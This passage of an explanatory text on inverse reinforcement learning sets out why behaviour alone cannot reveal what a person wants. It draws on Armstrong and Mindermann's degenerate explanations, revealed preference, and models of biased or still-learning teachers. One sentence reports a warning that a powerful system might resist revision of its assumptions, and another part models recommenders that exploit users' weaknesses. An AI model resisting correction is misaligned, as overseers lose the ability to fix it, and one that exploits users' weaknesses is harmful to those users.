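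The half arises because every reward function has an exact opposite, and any policy's regrets under the two add up to the full gap between the best and the worst policy. At least one of the regrets is therefore half the gap or more. For example, someone who cares about the rug gives a reward of 0 to crossing it, 2 to going round and 1 to staying put. Someone with the opposite reward function gives 0, −2 and −1. The robot's regret is 0 for the first person and 2 for the second if it goes round, 2 and 0 if it crosses, and 1 for both if it stays put. No policy can guarantee a regret below 1.

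### Explanations that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any policy. They call these explanations degenerate because each can be written down without learning anything about what the person wants. The table applies them to someone who always goes round the rug.

| Planner | What the person supposedly wants | How they supposedly choose | What a robot serving them would do |
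|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing: every option is worth 0 | They go round whatever they want | Anything |
| Greedy | To do what they do: going round is worth 1, everything else 0 | They pick the option with the highest immediate reward | Copy them |
| Anti-greedy | Not to do what they do: going round is worth −1, everything else 0 | They pick the option with the lowest immediate reward | Avoid whatever they do |

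Under the indifferent and greedy planners, none of the person's actions count as mistakes, while under the anti-greedy planner all of them do. None of the three separates the person's good choices from their mistakes, and a robot would have to make that distinction to serve the person better than it could by copying them.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in the greedy explanation gives the anti-greedy one. The same reversal works for any planner and reward that fit the observed behaviour. A person who plans with p and wants R behaves identically to someone with exactly the opposite planner and reward.

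The Boltzmann model has the same symmetry. The probability of an option depends on β and r only through their product, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same. Someone who cares about the rug and has β = 1 goes round it with probability 0.67, as before. Someone else wants wheel marks on the rug, with rewards of 0, −2 and −1, but has β = −1 and so tends to choose what they like least. Their weights are exp(−1 × 0) = 1, exp(−1 × −2) = 7.39 and exp(−1 × −1) = 2.72, the same as the first person's. They also go round with probability 0.67, and the two people's probabilities match for every other choice they could face.

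Suppose a robot starts by giving these two preferences a probability of 0.50 each. If it knows that β is 1, seeing the person go round once raises its belief that they want a clean rug to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09), or 0.88. If it considers β = 1 and β = −1 equally likely, its belief stays at 0.50 however many demonstrations it sees. If it is 90% sure that β is 1, its belief rises to 0.80 after one demonstration and approaches 0.90 as demonstrations accumulate. It cannot go higher because the demonstrations do not reduce the robot's 10% doubt about the person's rationality.

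Designers rarely notice this because they assume β is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they want. Behaviour does not establish this assumption, though it is so natural that it hardly seems like one.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Many theories usually fit the same data, and scientists tend to prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would let a robot infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They measured simplicity using a standard measure called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

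The shortest program for the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy outputs a planner and a reward function. One extra instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. In the greedy pair, for example, the reward function gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes, and the planner picks the action with the largest reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

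How much "slightly" amounts to depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the extra instructions add at most a small constant, c, to the length of the program. They acknowledge that nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language, and that only intuition supports the claim that c is small.

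The same condition covers the reversed pair, which can be written by adding only a double negation. Often the reversed pair should be no longer than the original, since an instruction to pick the smallest number is as short as one to pick the largest.

So far, the true explanation could still be as simple as its degenerate rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex, for three reasons. One is that human irrationality is very detailed. In an experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect known as anchoring. A full account of a person's planner would have to include how strong the effect is for that person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, along with the same details for every other bias.

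They also argue that people's judgements of what is rational depend on things outside the observed person's behaviour. Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. In studies of a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one explanation of someone's behaviour therefore adds information about the culture and history of the person explaining it. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, and have not found one.

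| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits the person's policy under some planner | Proved |
| Whatever the robot does, it risks at least half of the worst-case regret | Proved in the work by Everitt and colleagues |
| The three degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| The opposite of the true reward function has an explanation about as simple as the true one | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
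| The true explanation is clearly more complex than the simplest | Argued, and offered as a conjecture |

One objection to the conjecture is that showing the true explanation is complex does not show that a simpler one exists. If people's wants and ways of planning produce their behaviour, the shortest description of the behaviour might be a description of those wants and ways of planning. The degenerate pairs have to include the behaviour, so they would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer than it.

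One reply is that the true pair also determines how far the person falls short of their own aims in every situation. If no short program can calculate those shortfalls from the behaviour alone, any description that includes both the behaviour and the shortfalls must be longer than a description of the behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence, but not proof, that none exists. The reply also doesn't rule out the reversed pair. Even if the true pair were the simplest, the reversed pair would be about as simple and would lead the robot to do the opposite of what the person wants.

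A related objection is that the argument would also undermine physics, since one could replace the laws of nature with a bare list of everything that happens. However, a physicist can test a proposed law on new experiments. A robot that already predicts a person perfectly has no such test left, and two explanations that predict the same behaviour can lead it to do opposite things.

Other measures of simplicity do not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length. The indifferent explanation takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself, so it remains among the simplest. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent explanation, whose reward is always 0, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three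 degenerate pairs. But an explanation that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest could still satisfy that rule.

### The assumptions people share

People work out what others want all the time, often from a glimpse, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must do this using some shared assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions: beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

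Nobody who sees a chess champion win a match for a large prize concludes that the champion was trying to lose and failed. If the same champion beats a young child at home, that explanation becomes quite plausible, even though the moves might be identical. An observer who tells the two cases apart is relying on knowledge of what prize money and children mean to people.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a more formal example. Alice is playing poker and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if her opponent Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. Her call fits both explanations, even though their reward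 functions are exact opposites in this hand.

Knowing how Alice reached her decision would help an observer tell what she wants. If she worked out her chances from the cards, she wants the money, and if she worked them out from Bob's manner, she wants him to win. But an observer who looked inside her head would first have to know which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob. Watching her play when she could see Bob's hand would normally answer the question too, though Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this also relies on normative assumptions, such as that she does not lose her judgement as soon as she sees his cards.

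Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, list several kinds of normative assumption. Some interpret signs of emotion, such as the assumption that a red-faced person shouting insults is probably angry and that this is not a good thing. Others rank a person's preferences, for example by putting moral values above tastes, or say how to extend preferences to situations the person has never met. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too complex to write by hand. They expect programmers to try some assumptions and revise them after seeing what the system does, but warn that a powerful system might resist revision before the process is complete.

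The essay *humans interpreting humans* suggests assuming that one person's model of another is informative about what the other wants and how rational they are. A robot could then learn from human observers instead of needing its own theory of human mistakes. But interpretations differ between cultures and individuals, so the robot would still have to decide whose to trust.

Large language models may already contain many of these shared assumptions, since people often write about what others want and where they went wrong. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to choose between written descriptions of lives that differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. The model's choices predicted a person's choices better than another person's did. This suggests that a robot could learn many of the assumptions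 it needs from text. The theorem still applies, because the robot would have to assume that people's written judgements about wants and mistakes are broadly right. A household robot would also have to connect those judgements to what it sees in a kitchen, which the study did not test.

Designers of IRL methods usually make far fewer assumptions, such as a positive β and random errors. *Modelling a teacher who makes mistakes* covers methods that assume or learn particular biases.

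### Revealed preference

Economists have long used the simple normative assumption that people choose what they prefer. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, trace this idea of revealed preference to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. The assumption removes the ambiguity between planner and reward by fixing the planner in advance. If people are fully rational, someone who picks tea over coffee must prefer tea.

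*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that AI researchers who try to learn preferences from behaviour often take for granted that people approximately maximise expected utility, that a reward function can represent people's preferences, and that those preferences adequately represent people's values. It disputes all three, partly because people have limited powers of thought and partly because some of their values cannot be measured on a single scale.

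Armstrong and Mindermann consider revealed preference an acceptable approximation in many cases, but they note that failing to reach an achievable goal does not mean wanting to fail. Strictly applied, revealed preference would imply that someone who misses the same train every Monday prefers to miss it. Economists have developed alternatives, including the theory that people are "boundedly rational", or mostly rational with certain limits, but these replace one assumption about the planner with another.

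Asking people what they want gives what economists call stated preferences. Franklin and colleagues point out that people may answer dishonestly and that a question's wording can change the answer. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, an answer is one more action that the planner produces. A robot that hears "I wish I had gone to the gym" still has to decide whether the person means it, is being polite or has misjudged themselves. Asking therefore helps only if the robot assumes something about how answers relate to wants.

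Companies often trust what users do more than what they say. Gorman and Armstrong describe how Netflix began with users' film ratings but later found that viewing records served its business better. They built a simple model of the risk of relying on such records. Each day, a recommendation system picks one of 1,000 videos for a simulated user. The user is more likely to finish the video if it matches their preferences, and also if its tricks, such as cliffhangers, match their weaknesses, but only the match with their preferences benefits them.

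In Gorman and Armstrong's model, a system with information about users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, while a system that always picked the video the user would value most managed about 46%. On a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, the first system's videos were worth about −2.4 to the user and the second's about +3. Treating a finished video as evidence of preference would therefore rank the worse system higher. These numbers follow from the model's setup, so they illustrate the problem without showing how large it is on real platforms. Gorman and Armstrong also cite a real experiment in which some clicks came from users who could not find the information they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would have made the search harder.

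Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which people's preferences shape their behaviour and their behaviour creates new preferences. A recommendation system that learns from clicks also influences later clicks, so its data partly reflects its own recommendations. If someone starts buying a product after a manipulative advertising campaign, they may now want it, or their preferences may be unchanged and they may have lost some control over their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit the same policy, because a policy includes how a person acts when someone manipulates them.

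### When only traces remain

Sometimes a robot sees only the results of a person's behaviour. Since those results depend on the person's policy, the robot cannot learn more from them about what the person wants than it could from complete knowledge of that policy. In Shah and colleagues' study, a robot inferred from an intact vase that Alice had been avoiding it. This inference therefore needed a normative assumption as well, which was that Alice was Boltzmann-rational.

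Their method considers every past trajectory that could have ended in the state the robot finds:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(trajectory | θ)

Here s₀ is the state on arrival and θ lists the weights of Alice's reward function. The sum is over all trajectories that end in s₀. The method searches for the weights that make the observed state most probable.

Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Someone must have put effort into arranging them, so their position is evidence of what people there want. A clean rug can be similar evidence in the coffee example. Suppose each crossing leaves a permanent mark on the rug, and the robot arrives after the owner has fetched coffee once. With β = 1, an owner who cares about the rug leaves it unmarked with probability 0.91, and an owner in a hurry does so with probability 0.33. A clean rug therefore raises the belief that the rug matters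 from 0.50 to 0.73, the same increase as from watching the owner walk around it. If the rug is still clean after five errands, the belief rises to 0.99.

These figures depend on a history the robot did not see. If the owner has just moved in and has not fetched any coffee, the clean rug is no evidence and the belief should stay at 0.50. Suppose instead that the owner has run five errands, but there is a 50% chance that a cleaner removed all marks just before the robot arrived, whichever the owner cares about. The probability of a clean rug is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.91⁵ = 0.81 if the rug matters and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.33⁵ = 0.50 if speed matters, so the belief rises only to 0.62.

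The robot must also know which traces each action leaves. In the room that Shah and colleagues simulated, walking on a carpet left no mark, so the final state contained almost no evidence about whether Alice minded doing so. Given Alice's starting point, the robot even inferred that she slightly liked carpets, because most routes to her destination crossed them. It no longer inferred this when it considered many possible starting points.

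Making the robot uncertain about where Alice had started also fixed the failure with the distant vase. The robot considered starting points from which the vase would have been in her way, so it left the vase alone, even though she had never actually encountered it.

Shah and colleagues' other simulations tested what else a robot could infer from a single state:

- **A toy train** ran round a track by itself. The robot knew how the train moved, so it did not mistake the train's position for something Alice had chosen.
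- **A basket** held two apples and stood near some trees. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples in it and picked more, although nobody had given it a task.
- **A battery** was missing, and the toy train that used it was still running. The robot could hardly tell whether Alice liked a running train or disliked batteries. It kept the train running, which was right in this case.

The researchers also gave the robot wrong figures for how long Alice had been in the room. If the figure was too low, the robot remained unsure about her preferences. If it was too high, the robot still correctly inferred what to avoid, since a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it did worse at inferring what to do, because someone who collects two apples in a hundred steps appears to care much less about apples than someone who collects them in a few.

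These rooms were small enough for a computer to consider every possible past. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to more complex simulations by training one model to predict the previous action and another to predict the previous state. Their program works backwards from the observed state to a likely past, then forwards again to simulate what someone with the current reward weights would have done. It adjusts the weights until the two simulations agree. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on one leg, the program could work out how the cheetah had reached that position and reproduce the skill. The snapshot included the speed of each joint and came from a program trained to perform the skill well, so the experiment did not test whether the method works when the person being observed is clumsy or distracted.

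*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) removed the need to assume a fixed length for the past. Its method adds up past trajectories of every length and works on a snapshot taken partway through a task. In one example, the model's inference about which gem the figure was trying to reach matched human observers' judgments.

Simulating the past better does not help distinguish what people want from what their limitations kept them from doing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that assumes he had time will conclude that he likes the mess or at least does not mind it. Shah and colleagues point out the reverse problem, that people value some things they did nothing to bring about. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, so the method would not infer this preference. Shah and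 colleagues consider this gap minor for a household robot but potentially important for more capable systems.

### Predicting conduct in new situations

Armstrong and Mindermann's robot knows what the person would do in every situation. Real observers see behaviour only in the situations that have come up, and they often want to predict it in others. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied this problem for AI systems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. In their main results, they avoided the difficulty about rationality by assuming that the system always chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward, and that the observer can see the reward. They also assumed that the system is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer still does not know how the system thinks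 the world works beyond that environment.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment B works for all of them and treatment A for half. Among the other 60%, each treatment works for a third. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will choose for patients who also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level.

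The 60% may differ from the rest in ways that nobody has measured, and nobody has seen how they respond at the new blood pressure, so treatment B may not be the better choice. The system may believe that at the new pressure B would help two thirds of these patients and A none, so that B works for 80% of all patients and A for 20%. Or it may believe that A would help all of them and B none, so that A works for 80% of all patients and B for 40%. Both beliefs match the data exactly, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

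The data do narrow the possibilities. Without any data, the advantage that the system sees in treatment B could be anywhere from −1 to 1. With the data, it must be between −0.4 and 0.8. To predict the choice, the observer needs a range that excludes zero. If f is the share of cases in which the new condition already occurred, and g is the difference in success rates in those cases, the observer can rule out the worse treatment only if

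f · g > 1 − f

This is Bellot and colleagues' condition in the simple case where the treatment does not affect blood pressure. The known advantage must outweigh the largest possible disadvantage among the unobserved cases. Here the advantage, f · g, is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the possible disadvantage is 0.6. If 90% of patients had already had the relevant blood pressure, the advantage would be 0.45 and the possible disadvantage 0.1, so the observer could predict that the system would choose treatment B. Since g cannot exceed 1, this prediction is possible only if the new condition already held in more than half of the cases.

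Watching the system in several environments can narrow the range further. If the system learns that something about blood pressure will change, but the observer does not know how it will change, behaviour in the old environment cannot rule out any choice in the new one. Data about the new patients help somewhat, but when Bellot and colleagues supposed that the system would move to an older population, in which 90% of patients had the relevant blood pressure instead of 40%, their method still could not rule out either treatment.

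Behaviour reveals even less about whether the system considers its decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues define a decision as fair in the system's view if the system believes the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as another race or gender. They prove that any behaviour is compatible both with believing a decision is fair and with believing it is far from fair. An observer can learn more about whether the system believes a decision causes harm, because the success rates of the alternatives set upper and lower limits on the harm the system expects.

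Bellot and colleagues also relaxed their assumptions. If the system's beliefs may differ slightly from the data, the lower limit on the advantage of treatment B falls from −0.4 to −0.55. They then considered a system that pursues its own idea of health instead of the measure the observer sees. If the system's idea agrees with a good measured result at least 90% of the time, the advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the advantage can again lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the observer cannot rule out any choice from the system's past behaviour.

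## Modelling a teacher who makes mistakes

A designer cannot tell from observation alone which of a person's choices are mistakes, so they have to make an assumption about mistakes. The usual assumption is still that people choose rationally apart from random shocks, which Rawat and Rust describe as common to economics and IRL. Random errors average out as demonstrations accumulate, but a false belief or a bad habit biases the person's choices in the same direction every time. More demonstrations can then make the robot more confident in the wrong reward function.

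Researchers have tried four ways to account for a teacher's mistakes: writing a particular bias into the model of the teacher, learning the bias from data, fitting β to measure how unreliable the teacher is, or dropping the probabilities and assuming only a limit on how badly the teacher can do.

### Writing a bias into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who have false beliefs and people who abandon their own plans. It represents abandoned plans with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because 110 / 2 is only 55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days (worth 3.44) to $100 in 30 days (3.23), but switches to the $100 when day 30 comes.

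How people plan for a later change of mind depends on whether they expect it. A "Naive" planner expects to weigh things later as they do now, while a "Sophisticated" planner predicts the change and plans around it.

In the paper's main example, Alice sets out on the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe. The path passes a donut store, and she stops there to eat. Another branch of the same store was closer to where she started, so her route makes no sense whether she wanted donuts all along or wanted the cafe. A model that allows only for random errors has to treat her route as a large error. Beth, who has similar tastes, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

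Discounting can explain both routes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose donuts are worth 6 and the cafe 11, with k = 1. At the start, the near branch is 6 steps away (discounted value 0.86), the branch on the path is 7 steps away (0.75) and the cafe is 9 steps away (1.10), so Alice heads for the cafe. One step short of the donut store, donuts are worth 6 / 2 = 3.00 and the cafe, now 3 steps away, is worth 11 / 4 = 2.75, so she stops for donuts. Beth knows that she would do the same on that path, so she takes an 11-step detour to the cafe. At that distance the cafe is worth 0.92 to her, still more than the near branch.

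An observer can also infer the cafe's value to Alice from her choice. If donuts are worth 6 to her and she is Naive, the cafe must be worth between 8.6 and 12. With a lower value she would have gone to the near branch, and with a higher one she would have walked past the donuts. So her stop at the donut store is evidence that she prefers the cafe to donuts.

Evans and colleagues kept Boltzmann noise in the model and used Bayes' rule to infer the rewards, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planner together. They compared the results with the judgements of people who saw the same routes. The 120 participants who knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the cafe twice before rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Another 71 participants, who did not have that background, more often suggested that the walker did not know that a place was open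 or closed, or liked one branch better. The model's three most plausible explanations matched theirs.

In a last test, the walker chose donuts twice and took Beth's detour to the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. With a margin of 7 points, that result is compatible with an even split. But it counts against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since under that rule nearly everyone would have answered "donuts". Agreement with onlookers is still an indirect test, because the walkers were fictional and had no real preferences to compare with the model's inferences. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards.

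Building the wrong bias into a model of the teacher may give worse results than assuming no bias at all. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through the nights and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a robot that assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

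### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the planner instead. They had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This still allows a reversed planner paired with a reversed reward, so they added one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

- **Some rewards are known.** The first algorithm trains a neural network on tasks where the researchers know what the demonstrator wants, until it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. It then freezes the network and, on new tasks, adjusts the rewards until the network's output matches the demonstrations.
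- **The demonstrator is close to optimal.** The second algorithm has no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, infers rewards with it, and then adjusts planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The demonstrators were programs moving about small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some were Naive or Sophisticated discounters, some were short-sighted, and others were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version. The table gives the reward, as a percentage of the maximum, that a robot obtained by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function. The columns for fixed assumptions use the same kind of network, except the last, which uses an exact planner.

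| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, start from optimal | Assume optimal, exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Noisy, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy and Naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
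| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

With the same network, learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average. But the network is an imprecise planner, and its errors reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. For all six demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality and planning exactly did better than either learning algorithm. Shah and colleagues suggest that a false assumption of optimality can do so little harm here because a demonstrator who ends up on the best square, by any route, shows the robot where that square is, and the robot can then go straight there. For four of the six noisy demonstrators, the exact planner fell below 50% because it treated random steps as deliberate.

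The second algorithm also depends heavily on the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal. When the researchers left out the training on an optimal planner, the robot obtained 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet that version was better at predicting behaviour. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the full algorithm. A designer who chose between the two versions by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

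### Fitting β for each kind of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues make a more modest change. They keep the Boltzmann formula but measure a separate β for demonstrations, comparisons and stops.

Suppose the coffee robot's designer asks someone to act as though the rug matters. In ten demonstrations with an awkward joystick, the person goes round the rug five times, stays put three times and crosses it twice. The best-fitting β is 0.47. Asked ten times to compare crossing with going round, the same person picks going round nine times, which gives a β of 1.10. With these values, a later demonstration of going round raises the robot's belief that the rug matters from 0.50 to only 0.61, while one comparison favouring going round raises it to 0.78. A robot that used β = 1 for both would give the joystick demonstrations too much weight.

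β is a single number, so it cannot describe a systematic bias, but it can make the robot less confident. In simulations, fitting β improved inference from people who cared too little about the future and from people who judged an experience by its most intense moment. It did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best β for them changed with the reward they were pursuing, so a value measured on one task did not carry over to the next. The method also failed with extremely short-sighted people, for a different reason: the Boltzmann formula fitted their behaviour well, but about equally well under every reward function the researchers tried.

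Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method with seven people, on a grid where slippery controls made demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose the type of feedback, because it could ask for comparisons if the fitted β indicated that its teacher was bad with the controls. The study is small. Calibration is also limited because people may pursue a goal set by a researcher more or less carefully than one of their own, so the fitted β may not apply to their own goals.

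### Setting a limit on how badly people do

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a formula for errors. For each demonstrator k, the designer declares a number εₖ, the most reward that person could be losing compared with the best policy. The method keeps every reward function r for which

(reward of the best policy under r) − (reward of demonstrator k under r) ≤ εₖ

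holds for all the demonstrators. What remains is the feasible reward set. It can only shrink as demonstrators are added, and people who all perform badly can still narrow it down if they fail in different ways.

In a household where everyone wants the same thing, Ana crosses the rug two times in three and otherwise goes round it. Ben stays put two times in three and otherwise goes round. Besides the two familiar reward functions, the designer considers a third that gives 0 for crossing, 1 for going round and 2 for staying put, so the robot should keep still. The table shows how much reward each person loses on average.

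| | If the rug matters | If speed matters | If stillness matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Ben | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 |

If the designer declares a limit of 1.5 for both, Ana's behaviour rules out stillness and Ben's rules out speed, which leaves only the rug, although neither of them goes round it more than a third of the time. Under a Boltzmann model with one β for both people, the same data don't favour any of the three reward functions, because with equally many demonstrations from each person, the three options come up equally often.

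Kim and colleagues prove that this method can recover the true answer even if no demonstrator is near-optimal. Together, the demonstrators must expose every seriously wrong reward function, and those who expose one must have declared limits close to their actual losses. The method was tested on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly optimal policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

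They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems from five simulated demonstrators, each competent with one of five tools. The learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above an answer with at most one error 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. Scoring every answer the same would have given 50%.

The result depends mostly on the declared limits. With limits of 1.2 for Ana and 1.7 for Ben, the only reward function left in the example is the one on which speed matters. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know the limits, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up on other data. A less obvious requirement is that the designer must know, or assume, that some other policy is worse than the demonstrators'. The method needs this policy because, as in Ng and Russell's version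 of IRL, a reward function that scores everything the same always fits. To avoid choosing that function, the method picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from the worse policy.

### Options the teacher never had

A teacher may choose well, but from a different set of options than the robot assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

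The harm depends on how the teacher's list of options differs from the robot's. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* compares robots that have the wrong list with robots that have the right one, in simulated grids with patches of lava. When both lists contained the best option, the average loss was close to zero. It is exactly zero if the teacher would choose the same option from either list and each list is as likely to be the teacher's as the robot's, because swapping the lists then turns every loss into an equal gain.

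Losses were larger when the best option was only on the robot's list. They averaged 0.23 if that list also contained everything the teacher could do. If the list left out some of the teacher's real options, losses averaged 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. The typical loss was zero in every group, so a few very large losses account for the high average.

The same kind of disaster can happen with the coffee robot. Suppose boxes block the way round the rug and guests are waiting, so the owner can only cross the rug once with a full tray or twice with half a tray. The second trip carries a penalty of 1 whether the owner cares about the rug or about speed. The owner crosses once. Because the owner would prefer this in either case, the robot's belief that the rug matters should stay at 0.50. But suppose the robot assumes the usual three options, with β = 1. These include two better ways of protecting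 the rug, which the owner didn't have, and leave out the worse option of crossing twice. The owner then seems to have rejected the better options, and the robot's belief that the rug matters falls to 0.12.

The researchers suggest giving the robot a long list, since a robot whose list includes all the teacher's options is less likely to draw the opposite conclusion. A long list also has a drawback, as the peanuts example shows. In another of their simulations, the teacher considered only routes that ended at a square marked as the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. Adding that one route made the robot choose a worse policy. If the teacher does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can at least detect that the list is wrong and fall back on something safe.

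### Teachers who are still finding out what they like

The models so far assume that the teacher knows what they want. Someone trying out desk layouts or a new kind of music doesn't know yet, so their early choices are experiments. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. In each round, the person asks for a machine, and the robot pulls either that machine or a different one. The person then sees the payout, but the robot never does.

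If the person already knew the best option and only slipped occasionally, the robot could choose whichever one they had asked for most often. If the person is still learning what they like, this strategy can fail permanently. Suppose someone knows they quite like tea, tries coffee once, gets a bad cup and goes back to tea. A robot that serves the most requested drink will serve tea from then on, and the person never has the second cup of coffee that might have changed their mind. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of failure happens with some fixed probability, however long the interaction continues. A robot that models the person's learning can do better by having them try every option enough times before it relies on their requests.

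The simulations tested five ways of learning over 50 rounds with four machines. A robot that wrongly assumed the person already knew their preferences made four of the five learners do worse than they did alone. A robot with the correct model of how the person learns helped four of the learners. It made the fifth, which was already close to the best possible, slightly worse because the robot's own training was imperfect. A rough model was often good enough. For example, a robot trained to help one simple kind of learner also helped the other three weaker ones.

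The easiest person to help was one who repeats a choice after every win and switches after every loss. This person does poorly alone because they leave good machines after one bad result, but the robot can infer from each request exactly what the last payout was. With the robot's help, they lost only 3.5 payouts compared with always pulling the best machine, close to the 3.2 lost by the best learner working alone.

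Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a robot that only watches can also learn more from a learner than from an expert. In their example, one button gives an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the fruits are switched. If the switch happens half the time, an expert knows that the buttons are equivalent, so their choice doesn't show which fruit they like. A learner doesn't know this yet, so if they get an apple and press the same button again, they probably like apples. With a reward of +1 for the fruit they like, −1 for the other, and β = 1, the probability that they like apples is 0.73.

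When the buttons never switch, the expert is more informative, and two presses of the apple button give 0.98. In a larger grid, learners revealed more than experts when choices were noisy (β = 2) and less when choices were reliable (β = 10).

Demonstrations from a teacher who is still learning can even distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping (described in *Demonstrations and the expert they assume*), because a learner responds to each reward as it arrives, before the differences cancel out. In one simulation with four such reward functions, an expert's demonstrations left the robot's probabilities for them unchanged, while 500 demonstrations from a learner with β = 5 led it to assign nearly all the probability to the correct one.

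The robot has to assume that the person it is watching is still learning. In the grid, Giles and Chan gave the true reward function an initial probability of 4%, and a robot that wrongly assumed the learner was an expert barely raised it after 181 demonstrations. A wrong assumption about how the person learned usually did much less harm. Designers often avoid the problem by letting people practise before recording begins. This suits a robot that assumes an expert, but it discards the evidence that only a beginner provides.

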